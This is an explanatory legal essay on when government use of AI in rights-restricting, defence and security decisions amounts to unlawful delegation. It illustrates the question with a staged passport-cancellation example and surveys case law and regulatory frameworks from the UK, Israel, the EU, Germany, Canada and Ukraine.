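# Step-by-step delegation of government decisions to AI where constitutional rights, defence and state security are at stake

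## The decisions in question and how a state justifies limiting a right

Governments regularly take away or limit people's liberty, property, privacy or freedom to travel, which constitutions and human-rights treaties protect. They also decide when to use armed force and whom to treat as a danger to the state. Officials have relied on computers in this work for decades and now rely on artificial intelligence as well. A decision is delegated to AI when the system's output settles the outcome, openly or in effect. Whether a government may delegate such decisions at all, and whether moving in small steps makes delegation easier to justify, are disputed questions of law and political philosophy at least as much as of engineering.

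### The passport example

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to cancel the passport of a citizen whom the security service suspects of planning to join an armed group abroad. Her file holds a tip from a foreign intelligence service, records of two trips to a town near the fighting, and messages to a man who later joined the group. She has an aunt in that town. She also has a job that takes her abroad every month. The ministry could bring AI into the case in four stages:

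1. The system summarises the file. An official reads the summary and decides.
2. The system also recommends an outcome, and the official decides.
3. The system decides, and an official reviews the decision before or after it takes effect.
4. The system decides alone, and the letter goes out without any official having looked at the case.

The point at which assistance becomes delegation is less clear than the numbering suggests, because what an AI leaves out of a summary can determine the outcome of a case.

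An AI system, in this context, is software that produces predictions, recommendations, text or decisions by methods learned from data. This includes language models and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks of many steps. Much of the government's older software is rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote down every rule it applies. The British passport policy of 2013, quoted at length in the High Court judgment *MR, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (Bean and Supperstone, 2017), illustrates the difference. One ground for withholding a passport is that the state brought the person home at public expense and the person has not repaid the debt, which a rule can test. Another is that the person's "past, present or proposed activities, actual or suspected" are so undesirable that holding a passport is against the public interest. Nobody could write that out as a list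 of rules, yet a learned system will produce an answer by comparing the file with patterns in its data. This second ground also leaves the Home Secretary wide discretion, so two Home Secretaries could read the same file, decide differently, and both stay within the law.

Ministers relied on other people's summaries long before software could write them. *MR* concerned a real cancellation, and human officials did the work of the first two stages. They sent the minister a written submission with supporting material and a recommendation to cancel. The judges saw nothing wrong with this, because the head of any large organisation has to decide with the help of submissions from junior staff.

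### What a restriction needs

Cancelling a passport is a rights restriction, an act of the state that limits what a constitutional or human right protects. It limits the freedom to leave any country, including one's own, which Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. Britain never ratified that protocol, so the claimant in *MR* relied on the European Union's free-movement rules, which still bound Britain at the time. The government had at one time argued that cancelling a passport bans nobody from travelling, but the courts rejected this because the whole purpose of the measure was to keep the man in the country. The European Court of Human Rights has held that keeping someone's passport for several years can interfere with private life as well, according to a summary of its case-law by Lexploria, a legal research service.

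Most constitutional rights can be limited, and the conditions are much the same across legal systems. The restriction must have a basis in law, usually a statute. People must be able to find the rules, which must be precise enough for them to foresee how the authorities may act and must also guard against abuse. Britain, however, cancels passports without a statute, under an executive power called the Royal Prerogative, and its courts have accepted the published policy as precise enough.

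The restriction also needs a legitimate aim. For the freedom to leave a country, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4* (2025) gives the full list: national security or public safety, public order, the prevention of crime, health or morals, and the rights of others. The country's economic well-being was deliberately left out, and a lack of resources or technical solutions does not count either. A ministry therefore cannot stop a citizen from leaving because examining her case properly would cost too much. Governments seldom lose on this ground, because the aims are broad and the Court usually deals with them briefly. Croatia did lose in 2003, after its authorities kept a man's passport over unpaid customs penalties without ever bringing proceedings against him, and the Court could find no legitimate aim.

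The next test is proportionality, which is where most of the argument takes place. British courts use the four-part version that Lord Reed set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), reproduced in vLex's *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*. The objective must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. The measure must be rationally connected to that objective (suitability). There must be no less intrusive measure that could be used without unacceptably compromising the objective (necessity). Finally, the harm to the people affected must not outweigh the measure's contribution to the objective. If the state takes away someone's passport, the harm is therefore weighed only against what taking that passport adds to national security.

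### The test with a human decider

If an official decides the passport case without any AI, the published policy is the legal basis. The aim is national security, which is plainly important enough to justify limiting a right.

Taking away her passport is suitable only if it would reduce a real risk, and the evidence of that risk has to be concrete. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a person's beliefs or religious practice can never be the sole basis for a restriction, and in an Italian case it was not enough that a man was the brother-in-law of a Mafia boss. The aunt therefore proves little either way. The messages may prove more, depending on what they contain. Russia's ban on private foreign travel for people who had once had access to state secrets failed this test because people can pass secrets abroad without travelling, and because nobody had assessed the danger that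 any particular applicant posed.

To assess necessity, the official has to consider less restrictive measures, such as regular reporting to the police or a ban on travel to the one region. She could get around a regional ban by flying to a neighbouring country and crossing by land. In *MR* the claimant pointed to a statutory alternative, a terrorism-prevention order. The courts had found in an earlier passport case, *XH*, that such an order would not work as well, because it lapses after two years and a fresh one needs evidence of new terrorism-related activity.

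In the final balancing, her monthly trips for work count heavily, as does the length of the measure. A restriction that was proportionate on the first day can become disproportionate if the authorities let it run without review. The Strasbourg court has found violations in many cases where a state imposed a measure automatically, without examining the individual's circumstances or reviewing the case later. In urgent cases the authorities may act before they have all the information, but they have to gather the rest afterwards. A careful official might cancel the passport for six months, give her as many of the reasons as secrecy permits, and set a date for review. If the foreign service has withdrawn its tip by then, the authorities may have to return the passport.

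Human decision-makers also make mistakes under this test. In *MR*, officials first told the minister that the man's trip to Prague had been a "dry run" to probe border security, and later dropped the claim. The judges upheld the cancellation because they thought the trip was a very minor part of the case and the outcome would almost inevitably have been the same without it. A decision can therefore pass the test despite a mistake, but somebody must have weighed the particular person's situation. This is one reason the test is hard to reconcile with a system that applies the same learned pattern to everybody.

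### Absolute rights and emergencies

Some rights are not subject to this proportionality test. No aim justifies torture, slavery, or punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

A state may partly suspend other rights during an emergency, which is called derogation. Article 15 of the European Convention permits this in war or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must also observe its other obligations under international law and notify the Council of Europe of its measures. The article does not permit derogation from the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, or from the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects a longer list of rights from derogation, including freedom of thought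 and recognition as a person before the law. A right can have limits even if a state cannot derogate from it. For example, the right to life stays in force through any peacetime emergency, but the police may kill where that is absolutely necessary to save a life.

States can derogate from the freedom to leave a country, so an emergency could widen the ministry's powers over the passport. The ministry would still have to give grounds. France declared a state of emergency after terrorist attacks and used its emergency powers to impose home curfews on people it expected to cause violence at a climate summit. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the Strasbourg court accepted the link to the emergency for one of the two applicants. For the other, the authorities had little evidence beyond radical political views, and the Court held that this did not establish a risk.

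### Defence, state security and ordinary administration

A defence decision concerns armed force or military readiness, such as whether to strike a target or call up reserves. A state-security decision, like the one in the passport case, protects the state from espionage, terrorism or subversion, and usually rests on secret information about individuals. Both differ from ordinary administrative decisions, such as who gets a housing benefit, where the criteria are public, the claimant knows most of the facts, and the state can pay back what it wrongly withheld. Ordinary administration can still ruin people, as it did in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used an algorithmic system to flag possible childcare-benefit fraud and drove thousands of families into debt by reclaiming their benefits. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

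In *Everett* (1988), the English Court of Appeal included making war and mobilising the armed forces among the matters of high policy that courts will not review. It called the refusal of a passport an administrative decision, which courts will review, though how closely they will do so is a separate question.

National security is a ground for limiting rights, because a state that cannot protect itself cannot protect anyone's rights. It is also a reason for judges to defer to the executive. The constitutional argument for deference is that these decisions belong to the executive. Lord Hoffmann said in 2001 that what the interests of national security require is "not a matter for judicial discretion", and the Supreme Court repeated the passage twenty years later in Shamima Begum's case (ObiterJ, *Shamima Begum loses in Supreme Court*, 2021). There is also a practical argument, which is that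 ministers have better information. In *Shvidler* (2025), on sanctions against Russia, the UK Supreme Court gave ministers a wide margin for both reasons, and the majority stressed the government's access to experts and secret material (quoted in LawTeacher, *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*). In *XH*, the High Court applied similar reasoning to the cancellation of a passport. According to the law reporters at ICLR, it treated the decision as a forecast of risk, which requires experience and expertise more than findings of fact.

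Not every judge accepts this deference. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares Lord Leggatt's dissent in that case to *Liversidge v Anderson*, the wartime ruling in which Lord Atkin alone refused to take the Home Secretary's word for the grounds of a detention. Even the majority's approach has limits. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains that in *Bank Mellat* itself the Supreme Court examined the evidence closely and struck down an order that cut an Iranian bank off from British finance. Still, judges are slowest to second-guess the state on the ground that lets it take the most from a person. They defer because ministers answer to Parliament and officials have long experience, so a ministry that let software decide would have to show that those reasons still held.

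### What governments use AI for in 2026

Nearly every rich democracy now uses AI somewhere in government, though mostly not for decisions like these. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found it in 35 of 36 member countries. Thirty-one used it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in policymaking. Civil servants mainly used generative AI to draft, search and summarise, as in the first stage of the passport example. Fewer countries checked their systems, with 14 requiring a risk assessment before deployment and 11 auditing systems afterwards. The survey leaves out Germany and the United States and covers 2023 and 2024, so use at the end of 2026 is probably wider than these figures suggest.

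American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in 2025. About half were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Law enforcement accounted for 54% of the Justice Department's entries and 36% of Homeland Security's. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. For more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses, some of the required information about safeguards was missing. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies moved 32 uses out of the most closely watched class, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the tool did not form the principal basis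 for a decision. In Britain, Mackenzie-Gray Scott's *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), written for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, puts the number of public-sector AI contracts at more than 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

The American inventories largely omit defence and intelligence uses of AI, because they contain only what agencies can share publicly. Information about military use tends to come from the press. According to *Wall Street Journal* reports cited by Brookings, the US Defense Department used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro.

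## When assistance becomes delegation

Summarising and drafting are the most common uses of AI in government. They count as assistance because an official still makes the decision. An agency delegates the decision openly if it lets the system issue the decision letter, and it delegates in effect if an official signs whatever the system produces. Consultation is close to assistance because the official asks for an opinion, weighs it and remains free to reject it.

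Automation is a looser term than delegation. It means only that a machine does work people used to do, which may not involve deciding anything. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, give the example of a roadside camera that detects a speeding car and sends its owner a ticket. The law already fixes the speed limit and the penalty, so there is almost nothing left to decide. Norway has automated most tax decisions about individuals and more than 70% of applications to its student loan fund. Galetta and Hofmann still think automation cannot remove discretion from public law, because programmers usually have to build some interpretation of the law into the software. Automating a decision therefore involves more delegation when the law leaves more open.

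### The rule against passing on a power

If a legislature gives a power to a particular person, that person may not hand it to somebody else without legal authority. Lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, which Law360 Canada's *AI use by tribunals and judges* translates as "a delegate cannot delegate". In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that improper delegation lets the designated person shed responsibility along with the work.

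English courts also apply the rule when power has not been formally transferred. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the court objected to a licensing authority that left its decision to a private board of film censors. A Home Secretary who approves other people's advice without considering it also breaks the rule. Taking advice is lawful as long as the adviser does not dictate the result.

A modern ministry could not function if the rule were applied strictly, since no minister can take every decision in person. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) solved this problem in English law. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions principles and recent perspectives* describes the solution as a presumption that officials in a department may exercise the minister's powers without formal delegation. The presumption covers statutory powers and prerogative powers, including the power to cancel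 British passports. In legal theory no power has been transferred, because the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", as Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions*, and the minister accepts responsibility for what the official does.

The presumption does not always apply. *Held to account* (Parpworth, 2020) discusses the case of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, who was interned in the 1970s under an order made by a junior minister. The UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the order personally, even though the junior minister was in the same department, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

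### Whether software can be a delegate

According to Sales, *Carltona* cannot be assumed to extend to software. A statute that lets an official delegate to another person does not necessarily permit "delegation" to an automated system, because legislators will seldom have had such systems in mind. It is even uncertain whether the system's output is a "decision" in the sense the statute requires. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) observes that English doctrine has come to allow a great deal of delegation within public administration since the 1940s, but concludes that it faces serious difficulties in accommodating algorithms.

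American lawyers have defended a more relaxed view. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compared machine learning with the physical instruments that governments have long used for weights and measures, and argued that officials could adopt it under existing US law. The comparison works better for a system that reads number plates than for one that rates how dangerous a citizen is. A scale reports a weight, and somebody else has already decided what weight is too much, whereas a danger rating includes part of the judgement about what counts as dangerous.

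Other writers doubt that software can hold discretion. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that discretion does not lie in the algorithm, and that the threat comes from how automation changes relations between the people and institutions around it. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, points out that public law, by default, attributes the exercise of statutory powers to a human who, unlike software, bears political and social responsibility.

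Even if software cannot receive a power, a ministry that lets software decide acts unlawfully, because no official has exercised discretion. An official who settles cases by tossing a coin acts unlawfully for the same reason, although the coin is not a delegate. Whether software can receive a power matters more to a legislature that wants to authorise automated decisions, since it would have to make some person answerable for them.

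### Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality

*Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality*, a Supreme Court of Israel case from March 2026, shows how an authority can give up its judgment without meaning to delegate anything. The appellant was a pupil in special education whose separated parents share responsibility for him. He spends eight days of every fortnight with his mother and six with his father. In 2023 the father moved to a flat six or seven kilometres from the school. The municipality first agreed to provide transport from there, but in September it told him that his son was not entitled to it, because the mother had custody.

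When the father's lawyer asked again in April 2025, the municipality refused again, this time because the father's home was not registered as the boy's permanent address. It quoted three sections of a circular by the director-general of the Ministry of Education on transport for the children of separated parents. The lawyer could not find the circular, and the ministry replied that it knew of no such document. An AI system had evidently invented both the circular and the quotations. The refusal letter also cited court rulings for findings they did not contain.

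The father went to court, and in July 2025 the parties settled. The boy would get transport from his father's address as long as he did not also need it from his mother's. The district court refused to award the father his legal costs, so the appeal to the Supreme Court concerned only those costs. The municipality continued to make false citations. It cited a nonexistent judgment to oppose the costs claim, and when the Supreme Court asked specifically about its use of AI, it attributed to a real judgment a finding that is not in it. It maintained that its decision had a sound legal basis and that any error was technical.

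In his lead opinion for the Supreme Court of Israel, Vice President Noam Sohlberg rejected the father's ordinary arguments for costs but allowed the appeal because of the AI. He ordered the municipality to pay 30,000 shekels, mainly for its conduct towards the family before the litigation. Earlier sanctions for unverified AI material had ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand shekels, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande.

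Sohlberg considered a decision that relies blindly on AI to be arbitrary, because nobody has weighed the facts or, in substance, exercised discretion. He thought such reliance worse in a letter to a citizen than in a court filing, where an opposing lawyer or a judge will probably notice an invented source. Most people who receive a refusal full of references will accept it, and those with the least knowledge and money are the least likely to challenge it. Officials may use AI to help draft a decision, but they must check the decision and its reasoning themselves.

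The court ruled only that the municipality had to pay because it had used AI without control on a matter of real importance to the child. Sohlberg called his wider remarks preliminary insights in an appeal about costs. He wrote that a duty to disclose the use of AI might make sense but that Israeli law did not yet contain one, although the legal website law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* lists transparency among the new duties. He also declined to say whether authorities might one day decide without humans if AI became more reliable than professionals.

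Only Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz made the argument about delegation. She joined the judgment of the Supreme Court of Israel and added her own remarks, while the third member of the panel, Justice Ofer Grosskopf, wrote only "I agree" beneath Sohlberg's opinion. Her remarks therefore carry persuasive weight but are not part of the ruling.

She thought the problem could go beyond arbitrariness, because the authority might have acted outside its powers. An authority may not give up its discretion, or delegate it without explicit authorisation. Careful use of AI as an aid respects that rule. But once judgment shifts from the human to the system, the system is no longer just technical help, like a calculator, a database or a drafting tool. In some cases, she wrote, this may amount to prohibited delegation. She gave the Ramat Gan refusal as an example, and thought it beyond dispute that a human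 decision-maker would have reached a completely different outcome.

That last claim is doubtful. The municipality had already refused transport from the father's home in 2023 for a different reason, that the mother had custody, and it might have refused again without AI. She was more convincing when she said that the father might never have found the fault if the letter had left out its detailed references.

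Kanfi-Steinitz also asked for more than a formal human check, citing research that people often rely too heavily on a system's output. Officials should know the system's limitations and have the competence and authority to reject its recommendations. Before adopting a system, an agency should examine whether the decision is suitable for AI.

### A score that counts as the decision

European data-protection law addresses the same problem by giving rights to the person affected. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on explicit consent. A government would normally need the exception for legislation,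 which must then include safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's view and to challenge the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for an organisation to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because a person is placed at the end of the process. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it described its methods in broad terms, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

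The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led to refusal in almost all applications. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score was calculated. Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted that for this point the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

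The GDPR does not apply to national-security activities, so the ruling would not bind the ministry in the passport example, but its reasoning still holds there. If a high danger score led to cancellation in nearly every case, the score would itself count as the decision, no matter who signed the letter. The same reasoning applies to the American agencies that took tools off the "high-impact" list on the grounds that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Whether they were right depends on what their officials do with the output.

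A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove delegation. Suppose officials follow 98 of a system's 100 recommendations. They may have stopped reading the files, or they may have read every one and found the system nearly always right. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to look at how the officials reached their conclusions, including in the two cases where they disagreed.

### Rules written in software

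A ministry can also give away part of its power before any individual case arises. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in 2008 that using automated systems in effect delegates the power to make rules. Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, considers this argument stronger now that courts and agencies use generative AI, which performs more kinds of tasks with more autonomy and less scrutiny of its training data.

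The "undesirable activities" ground in the passport policy shows how this happens. Before software can apply it, somebody has to choose which data count as signs of such activities and how strong the signs must be. Suppose the system recommends cancellation whenever its score exceeds 0.7, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.6 because the system has been missing cases. More people will lose their passports, although ministers have not changed the policy and the public cannot read about the new threshold. If the system learned from past cases, some of these choices are even harder to see because they were made when selecting those cases.

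In a chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), Herwig Hofmann, a professor of public law in Luxembourg, calls giving decision-making power to automated systems "cyber delegation". An administration moves closer to cyber delegation as it automates more phases of a procedure, from opening a case to investigating and deciding it. The label is useful because EU law already limits delegation, and lawyers can apply those limits to software.

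The main limits on delegation go back to *Meroni* (1958), in which the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated powers to a private company. A public body cannot delegate powers it does not have, and it must supervise whoever it delegates to. It also may not delegate discretion so essential to a policy that the treaties reserve it for the institutions. The EU courts have since relaxed this last limit, and EU agencies may now exercise even broad discretion within a framework of legislation. Hofmann concludes that the legislation must settle the essential elements and may not leave an AI tool to balance basic values, whether openly or by implication.

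Hofmann finds support in two 2022 rulings by the EU Court of Justice on fundamental rights. In a case Poland brought over online copyright filters, the court said that clear legal criteria are needed even more when an automated process interferes with a right. In a case on airline passenger data, it ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. Hofmann reads the second ruling as excluding technology that humans cannot review, not machine learning as such. On his approach, a ministry could probably let software match names against a list of known travellers, but it could not let the software decide how much danger justifies taking away a passport.

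If the ministry buys its system, these choices also pass to a company. Kanfi-Steinitz writes that decisions go to the algorithm and, implicitly, to the private suppliers who develop it. EU-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, hired a private consortium to build its biometric matching system. According to research that Hofmann and Pflücke cite, the agency will not have access to the training data and so cannot check it for bias. The contractor must submit to performance monitoring at least once a month, but Hofmann argues that the agency should also monitor whether the results respect people's rights.

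In a talk at the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law, Butler accepted that officials may sometimes properly defer to developers' expertise. It seems reasonable to defer on how to compare two fingerprints, but less so on how many innocent travellers a border system may wrongly stop, because that also depends on how much their freedom is worth. When a contract lets the supplier choose the error rate, officials delegate that judgment to the supplier.

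### A test for the passport case

Two questions help to identify delegation in an individual case. Would the outcome have been different without the AI's output? If so, could the official have explained what the output changed and why that change was right? If the output changed the outcome and the official could not have explained how, the system decided the case, regardless of who is recorded as the decision-maker.

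A test based only on whether a tool changes the outcome would be too strict. A search tool may change the result by finding a forgotten letter, but it has only assisted if an official reads the letter and can explain why it matters. Sales sets similar conditions for lawful use: the human must exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data.

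The test can miss an official who signs without reading if a careful colleague would have reached the same result. A ministry could check for this kind of rubber-stamping by giving staff old files with the system's recommendation reversed and seeing whether they notice. The Ramat Gan case poses a similar problem for the test, since the municipality might have refused transport anyway. Sohlberg's objection that nobody had weighed the facts applies either way.

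In the first stage of the passport example, the system only summarises the file. Suppose the summary mentions the citizen's two trips to a town near the fighting but leaves out her aunt, who lives there. The official cancels the passport, but would not have done so knowing of an innocent reason for the trips. Having read only the summary, the official cannot tell how it differs from the file. The omission has decided the case, although this is formally the mildest use of AI. A junior civil servant could also have left out the aunt, but a superior can ask that civil servant why, and the minister is answerable for what the civil servant does. An official who reads the file as well as the summary removes most of the problem.

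At the second stage, the system recommends cancellation. This is still assistance if the official studies the file, forms a provisional view and can then explain why the recommendation confirmed or changed it. An official who starts from the recommendation and looks only for obvious mistakes has probably delegated the decision. If the records showed that the official almost always agreed with the system, that would be a reason to investigate.

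At the third stage the ministry has openly delegated the decision, subject to review. If an official considers the case afresh before the letter goes out, the official may be the one making the decision, and the system does little more than recommend. If the review happens after the letter goes out, the citizen has already lost her passport on the system's decision.

At the fourth stage no official has considered the case, so the ministry has delegated the decision, even if a human would have reached the same result. This would leave a British ministry in a weak legal position, because it cancels passports under the prerogative and has no statute that could authorise automated decisions. If *Carltona* covers only human officials, the ministry would need Parliament to pass such a statute.

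## What counts as a step, and where the law stops

The four stages of the passport example differ mainly in how much of the work officials keep. A ministry can also delegate more while staying at the same stage. At the second stage, for example, where the system recommends and an official decides, the ministry might start using the system for firearms licences too, or let it recommend permanent cancellation when the longest period used to be six months. Each of these is a step, meaning a deliberate change that lets the system decide more matters, for more people, with more serious consequences or with less human involvement.

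### Five directions

A ministry can take a further step in at least five ways. It can use the system for more subjects, as with the firearms licences, attach more serious consequences to the outcome, apply the system to more people, or leave officials less to do. It can also make decisions harder to undo, for example by shortening the time for an appeal. Even if the ministry can return a passport within a day, the citizen may already have lost her job because she could not travel.

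A step in one direction can cause a change in another. Suppose one official spends 1,600 hours a year reviewing the system's recommendations. With 200 files, the official has eight hours for each. If the ministry runs the system over many more people's travel records and it produces 20,000 files, the official has less than five minutes for each, even though the official's role on paper is the same. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the official now has 400 mistakes a year to catch instead of four.

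The table places the four stages on each dimension, assuming that the ministry changes only the system's role.

| | 1. Summary | 2. Recommendation | 3. Decision with review | 4. Decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Passports, on security grounds | Same | Same | Same |
| Consequences | She cannot travel abroad | Same | Same | Same |
| People affected | As many as officials have time for | Somewhat more, if files take less time | More again, especially if review comes later | As many as the system can process |
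| Human involvement | Official decides from the summary | Official decides with a recommendation in hand | Official checks the decision | None |
| Chance of undoing | Official can stop a mistake before the letter goes out | Same | Same if review comes first; otherwise she has already lost the passport | Depends on her complaint or a later audit |

The first two rows do not change. A minister who told Parliament only which stage the ministry had reached would leave out what the system decides about and what happens to people as a result.

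### Ladders of autonomy

Engineers usually grade delegation on a single scale. The best-known comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that later writers usually cite, the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests a single course of action at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

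The second stage of the passport example is level 4. The third stage could be level 5, 6 or 7, depending on when the review happens and whether silence counts as approval. The ladder is useful because it separates arrangements that are all called "review". The first stage doesn't fit the ladder well, because a summary offers no options. Sheridan addressed this in a 2000 paper with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, which gave separate scales to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could then score high on analysis and low on choosing an action.

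Even the improved version describes only how a person and a machine divide the work. That was reasonable for an undersea vehicle, where the operator was the main person concerned, but a government decision also affects people other than the operator. The ladder doesn't measure how seriously it affects them. Software that fines people for late library books without asking anyone is at the top, while software that recommends whom to detain is at level 4.

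A ladder is still better than a simple division into human and automated decisions. Oleg Kipkaev, who heads a department supervising compliance with information-technology law at the Russian Prosecutor General's Office, told a meeting in September 2026 that such a division was no longer enough because there are so many variants in between. But a level number does not show whether an employee who presses a button to confirm a system's risk rating had studied the underlying data and could have disagreed, which Kipkaev wanted to know, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В Генпрокуратуре указали на разрыв между регулированием ИИ и практикой* (2026).

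*Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents", 2026), official guidance from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, sets out a six-level scale of delegation to AI, like the standard scale for self-driving cars. At level 0 a person does everything. At level II a person approves almost every result, at level III the system acts within set policies while a person monitors it, and at level V people only see reports afterwards. The ministry calls the scale indicative and applies it inconsistently. It lists Diia.AI, the assistant on the state services portal, as a level III tool, but also presents it as an example in the chapter on level II. A citizen can ask Diia.AI for an income certificate and receive it in the chat. This is harmless at either level, because the citizen asked for the certificate and can ask again if it is wrong.

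The ministry adds several limits that mostly don't depend on a system's level of autonomy. For example, an agent might pay up to 500 hryvnias (roughly ten euros) by itself but need approval for more. Even a highly autonomous system needs explicit confirmation before it does anything irreversible or makes a decision about a particular person, such as a sanction. Decisions about people's fates, including criminal prosecution, may not be delegated at any level. Autonomy should not be high in the civil service and the courts, partly because the work involves state secrets.

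The result in the passport case depends mostly on these additions. They would let the system prepare a cancellation and the case for it, but an official would have to confirm the cancellation before it took effect. That rules out the fourth stage and the version of the third in which review comes afterwards. But the document only makes recommendations, so a ministry would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

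The additions are not always consistent. The ministry would reserve full autonomy for isolated, low-risk settings where mistakes are reversible, yet its examples include high-frequency trading and cyber defences that switch off whole segments of a network. It chose those examples because people are too slow for the tasks, not because the tasks are safe.

### Grading by discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automated means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is room to decide what to do once the legal conditions for acting are met, while a margin of appreciation is room to judge whether they are met, which courts review only to a limited extent.

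*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of the country's rules on automated administration, found few practical examples. It names notices charging households the broadcasting fee and motor vehicle registration. Seven federal states have rules identical to section 35a. Bavaria dropped its restrictions in 2022 and instead requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly. They must also offer people non-digital advice and hearings.

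The German test is attractive because software cannot take over a choice that the law does not give anyone. But a mandatory decision can still require difficult judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a law that turns on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Once an authority has found such an interest, it may have no discretion over the outcome, and because a court can review the finding in full, it may have no margin of appreciation either. Some German scholars would exclude such decisions from full automation as well, but the legislative history does not support their reading.

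Under section 7 of Germany's Passport Act, the authority must refuse a passport if specific facts justify the assumption that the applicant endangers the security of the country. Under section 8, it may withdraw an existing passport on the same grounds. The word "may" gives the authority discretion, so section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act rules out an automated withdrawal. A refusal involves no such discretion. If a legal provision permitted automated refusals and the courts found no margin of appreciation in the assessment of danger, section 35a would let software refuse a passport that it could not withdraw. Both decisions require the same difficult assessment of how dangerous the person is.

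Discretion can also disappear in a particular case because only one outcome would be lawful. Lawyers call this discretion "reduced to zero", and full automation may then be permissible. Internal guidelines that bind officials to one way of using their discretion are another borderline case. Both exceptions are risky for the passport example. Somebody has to examine the citizen's file to know that only one outcome is lawful, and if the system does that, it has already made the judgement the rule was meant to keep from it.

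Section 35a covers only fully automated decisions, and German law places few restrictions on systems that merely support an official. Section 35a would therefore not apply to the second stage of the passport example, even if the official always agreed with the system. More specific legislation also overrides section 35a. Tax authorities, for example, may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. An official has to do so if the risk-management software flags the return, the tax office selects it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for this in a special section of the form. Parliament could write a similar rule for passports, with section 35a serving only as a reminder to be cautious.

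### Grading by impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels according to their impact on matters such as rights, health and economic interests. The Treasury Board's directive took effect in 2019, and the Board has since revised it. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Level I impacts are reversible and brief, level II impacts are likely to be reversible and short-term, level III impacts are difficult to reverse and ongoing, and level IV impacts are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

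Unlike a ladder of autonomy, this takes into account how serious the consequences are and how likely it is that they can be undone. Losing a passport for six months would probably be level III for a woman whose job takes her abroad every month, so an official would have to decide, but it might be level II for a retired person with no plans to travel. The department has to give the system one level before it knows who will be affected, so it will protect people who need to travel for work only if it rates the system by its serious cases.

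Departments determine a system's level by filling in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a risk score, given as a percentage of the maximum, and level III begins above 50%. A second set of questions covers safeguards such as consultation and testing for bias. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction moves a system with a risk score of 55% into level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Better safeguards do reduce risk, which gives the deduction some justification. But testing a system for bias does not reduce the harm to a person who loses a passport, and the deduction can remove the official that person would otherwise have relied on.

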